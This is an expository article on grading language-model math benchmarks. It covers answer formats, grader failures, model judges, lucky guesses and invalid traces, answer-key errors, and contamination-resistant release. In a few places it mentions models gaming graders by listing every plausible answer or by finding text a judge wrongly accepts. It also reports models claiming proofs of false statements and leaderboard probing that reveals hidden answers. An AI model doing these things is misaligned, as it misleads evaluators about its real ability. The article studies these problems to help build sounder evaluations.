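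A model asked what percentage of the passengers are still aboard may answer 37.5, without the % sign. Math-Verify marks 28 wrong when the key has 28%. ArtiomNosov pointed this out to its developers in *Enhance percentage handling to accept raw numbers without % symbol* and asked them to accept both. Some other graders already accept any number that is a hundred times too large or too small. If such a grader reads the key 37.5% as 0.375, it accepts 37.5, but it also accepts 0.00375, which is wrong on any reading of the question. It is safer to add "Include the % sign" to the question.

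Changes in a percentage need more care. If the share of passengers with return tickets rises from 40% to 50%, it rises by 10 percentage points, or by 25% of its original value. A response of "10%" might be the rise in points, loosely written, or a wrong answer about the relative increase. The author should ask "By how many percentage points did the share rise? Give only the number."

English uses a comma to separate thousands and a full stop as the decimal point, and German does the reverse, so "1,250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty in English but one and a quarter in German. A grader that deletes every comma turns the German "0,375" into "0375" and reads it as 375. Deleting commas only before groups of three digits doesn't help, because "375" is such a group. The grader can reject numbers with a lone zero before the comma, but a model's answer of "1,250" could follow either convention.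 The question should include the instruction "Use a full stop as the decimal point, and don't separate thousands."

The mixed fraction 1 3/8 equals 11/8, but a grader that removes every space turns it into 13/8, so step 2 strips spaces only from the ends. A program that parses LaTeX can also read the mixed fraction as 1 multiplied by 3/8. Authors can avoid both problems with the instruction "Write fractions above 1 in the form 7/4, not 1 3/4."

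Most responses contain several numbers. If one ends with "So 18/48 = 3/8 of the original 48 passengers are still aboard," a program that takes the last number gets 48 instead of 3/8. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* looks for the most explicit answer formats first and takes the last match if there are several. The documentation recommends asking the model to put its answer in a LaTeX box. In plain text, the instruction could be "End with a line that contains only 'Answer:' and one number." The grader should reject a last line such as "3/8 or 1/4", because otherwise a model could list every plausible answer and get the mark.

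Math-Verify also drops units, so it reads "10 cm" as 10. This works when the question asks for centimetres, but the program would also accept "10 cm" if the right answer were 10 metres. Adding "Give the length in metres, without the unit" to the question at least makes clear what a bare 10 means.

### Rewriting questions to fit

Every answer in the AIME competition is an integer from 0 to 999. For *SBSC*, a method for solving competition problems with code, Singh, Biswas and colleagues (2025) wanted integer answers from other competitions too. They removed the options from 475 problems in the multiple-choice contest AMC-12, and had GPT-4o add a line to questions whose answers weren't already integers. In one problem, the answer was the probability that an urn ends up with three balls of each colour, which is 1/5. With the added line, the solver must instead give m + n, where m/n is that probability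 in lowest terms, so the answer becomes 6.

The same change turns the ferry answer from 3/8 into 11, but the extra step adds a new way to fail. A model that leaves the fraction as 18/48, which the six-step grader would accept, now gets 66 instead of 11.

The sum also loses information. Five fractions between 0 and 1, in lowest terms, give 11: 1/10, 2/9, 3/8, 4/7 and 5/6. A model that mistakenly arrives at 2/9 instead of 3/8 would get full marks. Asking for 100m + n avoids this, because 3/8 gives 308 and no other fraction with a denominator below 100 does.

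Rewriting a question so that its answer is a single number can also help the model, by revealing the form of the original answer. Some answers in MATH look like (2 + √2)/4. A question writer could say that the answer has the form (a + √b)/c, ask for a + b + c, and put 8 in the key, but this reveals that the answer contains a single square root. That may be acceptable if it gets an irrational answer into a numeric benchmark. There is much less reason to rewrite a question whose answer is already a fraction, because a decent grader can handle 3/8 as it is. Rewriting also does little to protect against a leak, since a model that has memorized 3/8 only has to add 3 and 8.

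Not all multiple-choice questions can be converted to short-answer form. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026), a benchmark built from South Korea's university entrance exam, puts its 339 main questions into this form so that models can't guess from options. This works for "What is the area of the triangle?" but not for "Which of these statements is true?" The benchmark also includes the error rates of the students who sat the exam. Those students could see the options, so their error rates probably make the rewritten questions look a little easier than they are.

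### Graders that reject correct answers

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, is a widely used program for running benchmarks. While using it for their contamination experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues had it grade MATH's own reference solutions, which scored about 70% instead of the expected 100%.

MATH's solutions put the final answer in a LaTeX box. The harness removed the box before passing the answer to Math-Verify, which needs the box to recognise the mathematics. Math-Verify found nothing when given 9/7 as a LaTeX fraction without its box, so the harness gave the response no credit. The developers fixed this in August 2025 by passing on the whole solution, including the box. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that MATH scores from earlier versions of the harness may be too low.

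A simple answer format doesn't rule out this kind of mistake, since 9/7 is a standalone numeral. Benchmark authors can easily catch it before release by grading the reference solutions, which should score 100%, and a set of deliberately wrong answers, which should score 0%. Outsiders who have only the answer key can run the same test by putting each answer into a dummy response, such as "Answer: 3/8".

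The old grader for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran to compare openly available models, failed to extract some answers. It required each response to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Many models used different wording and were marked wrong. The grader found no answer in a response that concluded a man had 5 cars, with the 5 in a LaTeX box, and it failed to parse "100%".

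Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models with Math-Verify. On average, models got credit for 61 more of the 1,324 problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores, because they usually put their answers in boxes that the old grader couldn't read. The fault affected some models more than others, so fixing it changed the overall ranking, and some models rose by 200 places or more. A purely numeric benchmark would have been affected less, since some of the largest gains were in algebra, where many answers are sets or matrices.

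In *Skywork-Math*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried several grading programs on MATH and found that accuracy could vary by up to 5% between them. They thought GSM8K was easier to grade because its answers are integers. For their own results, they chose a grader that almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected quite a few correct ones. In a similar comparison on MATH in the Math-Verify documentation, the score was 8.0% with the harness's grader, 12.9% with one from the developers of Qwen, and 13.3% with Math-Verify.

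### Programs compared with model judges

Researchers describe a grader's reliability with two measures. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are really correct. Recall, which here has nothing to do with a model's memory, is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts. Suppose that a model truly solves a share s of the questions, the grader's recall is q, and it wrongly accepts a share f of the incorrect responses. Then

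reported score = s × q + (1 − s) × f

With s = 0.80, q = 0.86 and f = 0, the model's score drops from 80% to 68.8%.

The value 0.86 comes from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which tested three popular rule-based graders on questions from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o provided the reference verdicts, and it agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000 responses. All three graders had a precision above 99%, but on average they accepted only about 86% of the correct responses.

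Recall was lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only these models solve the most complex questions, whose answers are the hardest for rules to match. This difference in recall could reverse a ranking. For example, a model that solves 90% of the questions would score 77.4% if recall were 0.86, while a model that solves 80% would score 77.6% if recall were 0.97.

Rule-based grading does much worse when answers are more varied. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared a rule-based grader with Gemini 2.0 Flash on questions from many subjects. *StudyBench* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to recheck every response that its rules had rejected. The rules accepted 739 of 6,720 responses and the model accepted another 1,753, which raised measured accuracy from 11% to 37%.

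| Questions | Source of the reference verdicts | Share of correct responses that the rules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics datasets (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | about 86% |
| Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset among the four | GPT-4o | as low as 78% |
| General science (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 47% |
| Multi-part problems with varied answers (*StudyBench*) | Rules, then DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.65% |
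| Many subjects (*General-Reasoner*) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.2% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the responses and reference judges differ. *StudyBench* also treats its model's verdicts as correct without checking them. Even so, the differences are large, and the type of answer explains much of them. *General-Reasoner* found that its rules most often wrongly rejected lists and pieces of text. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) shows two graders based on Math-Verify disagreeing about a correct list of ten numbers that the model had split between two boxes, which can't happen when the answer is a single number.

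Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked at why rules fail. They took 226,000 responses that a rule-based grader had marked wrong, and two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. A manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake. (The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. If 700 of 1,000 responses are correct, a grader with a recall of 86% rejects 98 correct responses and 300 wrong ones, so about 25% of its rejections are mistakes.)

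The most common cause was ordinary language in the response or the answer key. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Requiring a single number as the answer removes most of the language and notation problems, but models can still format a number in unexpected ways.

Model judges accept many correct answers that rule-based graders reject, but they also make mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 fairly small models as judges, and the best were right about 92% to 97% of the time on mathematics. A 3% error rate is acceptable for many purposes, but it is too high for separating two models whose scores differ by one point.

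*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 127 disagreements between strict grading rules and a model judge. Based on a sample that one author reviewed by hand, it attributes about 68% of them to the rules or to errors in the answer key, and about 32% to the judge. But when the response had no boxed answer, the judge was nearly always at fault. In eight of the nine such cases reviewed, the response broke off before reaching an answer and the judge gave it credit for its reasoning, whereas a program would have found no number and given no credit.

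Huang and colleagues also found that many model judges accept meaningless text as a correct answer. Larger models were generally harder to fool, but some large mathematics models still failed often. Judges trained to give a verdict without first writing any reasoning failed much less often. This weakness matters most in training, where a model has many chances to find text that its judge wrongly accepts.

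Many researchers now grade answers with rules first and a model second. For GSM8K and MATH-500, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) removes spaces, commas and dollar signs, compares the answers, and sends only those that don't match to GPT-5.2. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses a model judge in mathematics only for problems whose reference answer is a description in words. In Huang and colleagues' tests, adding a model in this way raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%. But the model can only turn a rejection into an acceptance, so any errors it adds raise scores.

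When answers are numbers, a program can compare them with the key exactly, so a model is more useful for finding the final answer in a response. Park and colleagues used GPT-5 for both tasks. It read the whole response but judged only whether the final answer was equivalent to the one in the key. A model could instead copy out the final answer for a program to compare. The model should not see the key, because if the correct answer is 3/8, a model that has been given the key might copy that number from the working even when the response reaches a different conclusion.

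## What a correct number shows about reasoning

When a model answers 3/8 to the ferry question, even a perfect grader can confirm only that the number is right. The model may have reasoned soundly, from 24 passengers after the first island to 18 after the second. It may instead have made a mistake that still led to 3/8, recalled the answer from its training data, or guessed.

Mistakes that lead to 3/8 are easy to find. If a model mixes up the islands, so that a quarter of the passengers leave at the first and half of the rest leave at the second, it gets 36, then 18, and 18/48 is still 3/8. A model that averages 1/2 and 1/4 also gets 3/8, though the average has nothing to do with the question.

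Let s be the share of items that a model solves by sound reasoning, and g the chance that it gets the right number on any other item. The share of its correct answers that don't come from sound reasoning is then

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

If a model solves 60% of problems and guesses on the rest, 14% of its correct answers are lucky guesses when each guess has a 25% chance of being right, but under 1% when the chance is 1%. For a model that solves 10% of problems, the shares are 69% and 8%. So when a model rarely solves such problems, a correct number is weak evidence that it solved a given problem, unless the number is hard to guess.

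### The odds of guessing

A random guess at a four-option question is right 1 time in 4. A model that picked uniformly at random from the AIME's thousand possible answers would be right 1 time in 1,000. Over 30 questions, random guessing would average 7.5 correct answers on the multiple-choice test and 0.03 on the AIME.

Some evaluators give a model several attempts and count the question as solved if any of them is right. If each of k independent guesses has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Four guesses raise the chance from 25% to 68% when there are four options, and from 0.1% to 0.4% when the answer could be any of a thousand integers. With 64 guesses, the chances are nearly 100% and 6%. Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, though, and a model that makes the same guess every time gains nothing from extra attempts. Reporting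 the average accuracy over all attempts avoids the inflation.

Small integers and simple fractions are easier to guess than these odds suggest, because answers to real questions aren't spread evenly. A word problem about a bus rarely has the answer 817. The ferry question mentions a half and a quarter, so the answer is probably a multiple of 1/8. Half the passengers leave at the first island and more leave at the second, so the answer must be below 1/2. That leaves 1/8, 1/4 and 3/8. A model that has worked out only this much has a 1 in 3 chance of guessing correctly, compared with 1 in 4 on a four-option question.

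A tolerance further increases the chance of guessing correctly, because several numbers then count as correct. Benchmark authors can get a rough idea of how well guessing works by calculating the score of a program that always gives the most common answer in their key.

### Right answers with invalid steps

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct number comes with faulty working. They used iGSM, a program that generates grade-school word problems and records which quantities each answer depends on. In one problem, the solver must find the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees there and the number of organs in each. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16.

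With this record, another program can check whether each step of a model trace uses the right quantities, whether the arithmetic is correct, and whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question.

The models were small, with 124 million parameters and a design like GPT-2's. The researchers trained them from scratch on problems that needed up to 15 operations, always with valid solutions, then tested them on longer ones. The table shows the results for 4,096 problems of each length.

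| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

The hit rate g barely changed as problems got longer, although the last column might suggest that lucky answers became more common. At 15 operations, the model failed to give a correct answer with a valid trace on 69 problems, but it still got the number right on 20 of them, or 29%. The rate was 27% at 20 operations and 30% at 23. Correct answers became less trustworthy mainly because the share of problems with both a valid trace and a correct answer fell from 98% to 40%.

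A hit rate of about 30% is high, and the design of the problems probably explains part of it. There are only 23 possible answers, and multiplying by zero gives 0 regardless of earlier mistakes. A program that always answers 0 would score about 15%, more than three times the 4% expected from uniform guessing. The hit rate should be much lower on a contest with a thousand possible answers, so the 31.6% figure doesn't generalize to all numeric benchmarks.

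Not all 750 invalid traces show bad reasoning. The checker couldn't parse 352 of them. Another 384, or 16% of the correct answers, passed the checks on form and arithmetic but didn't fit the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. The checker rejects such a step even if the wrong quantity happens to have the right value. But it doesn't check whether a step should add or multiply, so it may also miss some errors.

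An invalid trace doesn't prove that the answer was lucky. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on traces that belonged to other problems. It correctly answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations, although every trace it wrote was wrong. A model that gave only answers got 88%. Evidently these models could do much of the computation for short problems without writing it down. Written steps mattered more on long problems. At exactly 15 operations, the answer-only model got 25% right, compared with 99% for a model trained on valid traces. The researchers warn against extrapolating from such small models to leading ones.

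### Contests marked by number and by proof

Researchers can compare leading models' scores on contests that ask for a number with their scores on contests that ask for a full proof. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on both kinds soon after the problems come out, which leaves little time for them to leak into training data.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5 averaged 91% on four numeric contests but only 38% on the proofs of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). For the IMO, the model wrote 32 proofs for each problem and picked the best through a tournament that it judged itself. An expert who looked through some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores without this selection would have been below 10%.

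IMO problems are also much harder than most numeric contest problems, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from asking for proofs. The order of the models is more informative. Grok 4 averaged 90% on the numeric contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80%, but Grok earned 5 of the 42 points at the IMO and Gemini 13. Many of Grok's first responses were very short, often just a final answer with no explanation. A numeric grader would give such a response full marks if the number was right.

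By May 2026, the gap had closed for the best model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report on MathArena, gives these scores, in per cent:

| Model | Numeric contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | Declined to "prove" false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8 | 74.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 | 14.2 |
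| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1 | 44.6 | 9.2 |

The USAMO is the proof-based US math olympiad. A year earlier, the best model available before the contest had scored just under 5% on it. GPT-5.5 now does better on its proofs than on the numeric contests, probably because the numeric average includes Apex, a set of 12 problems that every model tested in August 2025 failed.

Numeric scores give a fair idea of which models write good proofs, but they aren't a reliable substitute for grading the proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 was two points ahead of DeepSeek-v4-Pro on numeric answers but 14 points behind on USAMO proofs. The USAMO has only six problems, though, and *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that such small sets can't reliably rank models.

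The last column comes from a test in which researchers altered statements from recent mathematics papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it recognised that the statement was false or admitted that it couldn't prove it. Most models usually claimed to have a proof. A contest question with a numeric answer always has a solution, so it can't test whether a model will admit that it failed to find a proof where none exists.

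*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, lists MathArena's scores as of September 18, 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on AIME 2026. On TCSAlgBench, they scored 18.1% and 4.5%, under a different scoring method that covers five runs with a verifier's feedback. They also scored differently, 83.6% and 70.0%, on MathArena's June 2026 research questions, which ask only for a final answer. The AIME can't separate the two models because it has become too easy for them, rather than because its answers are numbers.

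### The case for grading the number

Numerical answers are cheap to grade. Balunovic and colleagues tested more than 50 models, and the model fees for all their experiments came to about $2,000. Generating GPT-5's 24 IMO answers alone cost about $200, and two experts then had to mark each one.

Checking a number is also more objective than grading a proof. MathArena tried three models as judges of the USAMO 2026 proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 85.7%, while the final score after human review was 74.4%. It overscored Claude Opus 4.6 by even more, giving it 66.1% instead of 47.0%, so it seems to have been lenient in general, not just biased towards itself. GPT-5.4 came within a point of the human-reviewed score for all three models compared. Models can therefore grade proofs accurately, but people had to check the grades to find out which judge to trust.

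Numeric scores are fairly consistent from one contest to another. Balunovic and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between model rankings on AIME and those on two university-run contests. If lucky answers dominated the scores, the rankings would agree much less.

Authors can also choose answers that are hard to reach by accident. They can list the mistakes a solver might make, work out the number each one gives, and change the question if any matches the key. In the ferry question, replacing the quarter with a third makes the right answer 1/3, while averaging 1/2 and 1/3 gives 5/12. Swapping the fractions for the two islands still gives the right answer, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. To catch that mistake, the author could go back to the quarter, have 12 people board at the first island after half have left, and ask how many are aboard at the end. The right answer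 is then 27, and a model that swaps the fractions gets 24.

Proofs that a program can check could be graded as repeatably as numbers and would also test the reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) built such a benchmark, ProofGrid, in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. Their checker ignores minor notation errors and reports the first serious error. They point out that mathematicians reject a result that comes from faulty reasoning even if the number is right. As an example of the difference between correct answers and sound reasoning, they cite o4-mini's reported score of 99.5% on AIME 2025 and its 6% on one set of ProofGrid tasks. On the same tasks, o3 scored 22%.

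That comparison involves different skills as well as different grading, because ProofGrid tests abstract logic and simple equations. A model could be good at word problems and poor at formal logic. But ProofGrid shows that objective scoring can cover more than the final answer.

### Errors in the answer key

Objective grading is only as good as the key, because a wrong key turns correct reasoning into a recorded mistake.

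In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for wrong answer keys in MMLU. They gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of them, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and the other had a right answer that neither the key nor the models gave.

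One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall, but all 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes away from net exports. A one-line worked solution would have made the mistake in the key obvious.

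Correcting the keys wouldn't change the order of these 12 models, since each would gain credit for the same 61 questions, or 1.1 percentage points. It could matter more for a contaminated model, because a model that had memorised the published key would get credit for repeating the key's wrong answers.

The evidence for some of the 63 errors is more independent than for others. An earlier expert review, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), had already covered 34 of them. Yue and Vance identified the other 29 themselves, in a benchmark that spans 57 subjects. The earlier review estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, including unclear wording and multiple correct options. In virology, it found errors in 57% of the questions it checked.

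When every model disagrees with the answer key, that is a strong sign the key is wrong, but this check misses many errors. The comparison included 85 keys that the expert review had already corrected, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a similar pattern on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. On seven questions, at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer, which the key marked wrong. Six of those questions had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

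Models' agreement on an answer that differs from the key is weaker evidence of a faulty key when fewer models agree. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys of a medical test that 12 other models had taken. On 94 of the questions that all 12 got wrong, at least eight models chose the same answer, and the auditor found fault with 59 of these questions. Clinicians have not yet reviewed its verdicts. Removing all 125 questions it faulted raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed their order.

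An answer key can contain errors even when the answers are numbers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied questions about images. Ten people had answered each question, and the paper called the official answer disputed if few of them had given it. Official answers were disputed for 20% of the questions with numeric answers and 0.2% of the yes/no questions.

Numeric answers make agreement between models more informative, since independent mistakes are unlikely to produce the same number out of a thousand possible answers. Models can still share a mistake, such as answering 1/4 to the ferry question. An auditor can use agreement to choose which items to check, but someone has to work through each problem, which is quicker with a published solution. Stanford AI Lab considers checking benchmarks by hand prohibitively expensive, partly because each subject needs its own specialists.

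### Finding the step that failed

Worked solutions can also show where a model goes wrong. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 449 university problems in science, engineering and mathematics, with solutions from the course instructors. A model split each solution into steps, each with its own question and answer, and people checked the result. For the ferry problem, the first question might be how many passengers are aboard after the first island, with the answer 24.

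Gao and colleagues used these steps to examine problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed. On the problems without images, the model usually answered 80% to 90% of the steps correctly when given all the earlier steps and the question for the next one. They think the model struggles to derive correct intermediate results and carry them through a long solution, and they conclude that single steps aren't the main difficulty.

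A modest error rate at each step could explain many of the failures, even if the model had no special difficulty keeping track of results. The unsolved text problems had about 11 steps on average. A model that got each step right 85% of the time, independently, would get all 11 right only 17% of the time.

Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence. Giving the model the question and answer for one step helped nearly as much as giving it a long list of step questions without answers, while giving it one step's question alone helped little. Including the answer made the biggest difference in the middle of a solution. A developer could use this to decide what to train, but couldn't learn it from a list of final answers.

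Worked solutions are less useful for scoring than final values. Gao and colleagues compared a model judge's verdicts with experts' on 305 responses. When the judge compared the whole response with the instructor's whole solution, it agreed with the experts 89.7% of the time and wrongly accepted about 20 responses, apparently because long, fluent working misled it. When it extracted and compared only the final values, it agreed 98.0% of the time and wrongly accepted about one.

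A numeric benchmark could get some of the same diagnostic value by asking for intermediate numbers. The ferry item could ask for the number aboard after each island as well as the fraction. The correct answers would be 24, 18 and 3/8, and a model that mixed up the islands would answer 36 for the first and lose the mark. The extra numbers reveal part of the solution, but a program can still grade them.

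### Solutions that only reviewers see

Authors can reply that the solutions don't need to be public. Trusted reviewers can check the key before release, and if an outsider later disputes an answer, they can look up the steps and correct any error.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is a test case for private checking. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its unpublished problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of the problems. The new version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

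Private reviewers did eventually find these errors, so the reply is partly right. But the errors had survived the original vetting, and outsiders couldn't have found them because they couldn't see the problems. Errors are easier to find when a benchmark publishes its questions and final answers, since anyone can solve an item and dispute the key. Reviewers with private solutions could then settle the dispute.

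Models have also made published solutions less necessary for outsiders. An auditor can have a model write a solution to check the answer key, just as a developer can have one write solutions to train on. This works least well on questions that models can't solve, which are also the most likely to have a wrong answer in the key. Under a stricter definition of a disputed answer, *Hard or Mislabeled?* found disputed answers in 53% of the questions that every model failed, compared with 13% of all questions.

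## How much of a benchmark to publish

Authors who worry about leaks can withhold much more than the worked solutions. They can hide the answer key, some of the questions or the entire test. Or they can publish everything and try to limit the damage in other ways.

### Publishing everything

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on programming, web design, office work and computer security, comes with everything needed to run and grade it, including the tests and reference solutions. An agent can't see the tests while it works, but anyone can download them.

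The Tencent team argues for openness mainly because it lets outsiders rerun any task and inspect its content. It contrasts this with closed benchmarks that companies build from their own users' sessions. Outsiders can't see how such a company chose the tasks, or rule out that the choice favours the company's own agent.

Reference solutions also help catch faulty graders. The team accepts a task only if the untouched files score 0.3 or less and at least one reference solution gets the full score of 1. Outsiders can repeat this check. Schaeffer and colleagues found the fault in a popular grader in much the same way, by having it grade MATH's own solutions.

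To limit contamination, the team rewrites its source material. Of the 80 programming tasks, 34 come from real changes to open-source projects. The team turned these changes into short, vague requests like those a colleague might make, so nobody can find the original discussion by searching for the wording of the request. The team also plans to replace released tasks with new versions from time to time.

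These measures work best on the day of release. After that, a crawler can collect the requests, tests and solutions together. The team acknowledges that new versions reduce this exposure but don't eliminate it. A model may also have trained on the original code. Full release therefore suits authors who can keep writing new tasks.

### Hiding the solutions or the key

Publishing a benchmark's questions and answers without worked solutions lets outsiders check less of it, but it keeps the authors' own solutions out of training data. A model can still memorise the answers, and a developer can have a model write new solutions.

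Hiding the answer key as well keeps the official answers from spreading with the questions. In translation experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues, test questions that leaked together with their answers caused most of the score inflation. But if the key is hidden, anyone who wants a score has to send the model's answers to the benchmark's maintainers. Xu and colleagues, who built the undergraduate mathematics test UGMathBench, object that this is inefficient and makes errors hard to analyse, and they published their answers.

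Keeping the answer key private also protects a benchmark less than it seems to, because a capable model can answer many of the questions itself. In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, training on a model's majority-vote answers worked nearly as well as training on the true answers.

Scores can also reveal answers. Suppose the maintainers report exactly how many answers were right. A developer submits a file, changes one answer from 1/4 to 3/8, and submits it again. If the score goes up by one, 3/8 is correct. Rounding scores to a whole percentage makes this harder, because one answer on a 500-question test changes the score by 0.2 percentage points, which usually leaves the rounded score the same. The maintainers can also limit how often each developer may submit.

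In 2025, Ishida and colleagues proposed a way to let everyone grade responses without publishing the true answers. A benchmark's authors write questions with several correct answers and put only one of them, chosen at random, in the key. For example, the ferry question could tell the model to add either 1 or 2, chosen at random, to the number of passengers still aboard. The true number is 18, so both 19 and 20 are correct, and the authors toss a coin to choose which to publish. A reader who sees 19 can't tell from the key whether the true number is 17 or 18.

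Even a perfect model should score about 50% on such a test, so a much higher score suggests that the model had access to the key. With 500 questions, a perfect model would get above 55% by luck only about 1% of the time. But the check can miss weaker models, because one that would score 20% without the key could memorise enough of it to reach 45% without being caught. The coin tosses also add noise to every comparison between models.

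### Holding questions back

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) combines a public sample with a held-out set. The benchmark tests knowledge of Thai law with 1,670 items based on court decisions. A public leaderboard ranks 33 models on 500 held-out items, spread evenly over 17 areas of law. The public sample has the same mix of areas, and developers can use it to study errors or fix formatting problems.

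A public set like this can also reveal contamination. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the held-out ones, it has probably trained on the public ones. The gap has to be fairly large to be good evidence of this, because a model that scores about 70% could show a gap of nearly 6 points by chance on two sets of 500 questions graded right or wrong.

Holding questions back doesn't hide their sources, and Angulo and colleagues count this among the ways a held-out set can still be contaminated. The NitiBench+ researchers copied the correct answers from court decisions, so a model trained on one of those decisions has been trained on the answer, even if its training data never included the question.

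Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, keep all their scored items private. M-GATE tests grammar and translation in 30 languages, and the researchers publish only the scores of more than 50 models and some examples that they never use for scoring. They point out that contamination can't be undone, even if it is detected. Secrecy should protect their grammar questions better than it protects NitiBench+, because linguists wrote the questions for the test and crawlers can't find them in earlier text. However, outsiders can't rerun the test or check it for mistakes.

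#### A private copy of GSM8K

Held-out questions can also show how badly a public test has leaked. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had human annotators write GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 questions that resembles GSM8K. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new questions. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the best models of the time scored about the same on both tests.

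This comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard, so the researchers tested both on people. Annotators who saw four GSM8K questions and one from GSM1k picked the odd one out 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions in 15 minutes, and 4.36 GSM1k questions in the same time. The new questions were apparently no harder, so difficulty doesn't explain the lower scores.

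A model that does equally well on both tests may still have trained on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues suspect this of the strongest models, because Mistral's largest model showed no drop even though its smaller ones did. In the earlier formula, a leak adds (1 − s)cr to the score, and 1 − s is close to zero for a model that can solve nearly every question.

Writing a copy of a finished benchmark takes a lot of work. The annotators wrote 2,108 problems, but only 1,205 remained after they were checked and then selected to match the size of GSM8K's answers. *Excess Separability* recommends an easier method: setting aside a random share of the questions while building the benchmark. The benchmark's developers can then release that share separately, or give it only to people who agree not to pass it on. Random selection makes the two sets similar on average without any matching.

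### Testing a model reveals the questions

To test a model that runs on its provider's computers, evaluators have to send the provider the questions, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k. They believed that providers don't usually train on such data, but they kept a small reserve of questions out of the test in case they were wrong. They also committed to publishing the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%.

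*TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private testing, points out that even a well-meaning provider may find it hard to recognise test questions and keep them out of training. The ferry question, for example, looks like any homework problem a user might send.

Evaluators can avoid this with open models by running them on their own computers. For closed models, TRUCE proposes that either the benchmark's owner runs the model or both sides use a secure computing environment. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) replies that companies often can't share the weights of a commercial model. It adds that private testing may limit how often developers can test, and that its costs put open-source developers at a disadvantage.

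A numeric benchmark has a small advantage here because the grading program runs on the evaluators' computer, so the provider receives the questions but not the answer key. A strong model could still work out many of the answers. The leak can't help the model being tested, since its training is already over, but it might help the provider's next model. Scores on held-out questions are therefore most trustworthy the first time a provider's models are tested on them.

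### Gated files, encryption and canary strings

Authors can also share their files only with approved users, as Prakash, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do in *QUARCH* with 2,671 questions on computer architecture. They encrypt the solutions with Fernet, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a file. The evaluation program decrypts the solutions only in memory, so it never saves a readable copy. They also hold back some questions for their leaderboard.

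Encryption keeps the solutions away from web crawlers and from people who copy files carelessly, but it can't stop an approved user from saving the decrypted text. It also doesn't remove copies that already exist, and some of the questions came from university exams that the researchers collected partly from the web.

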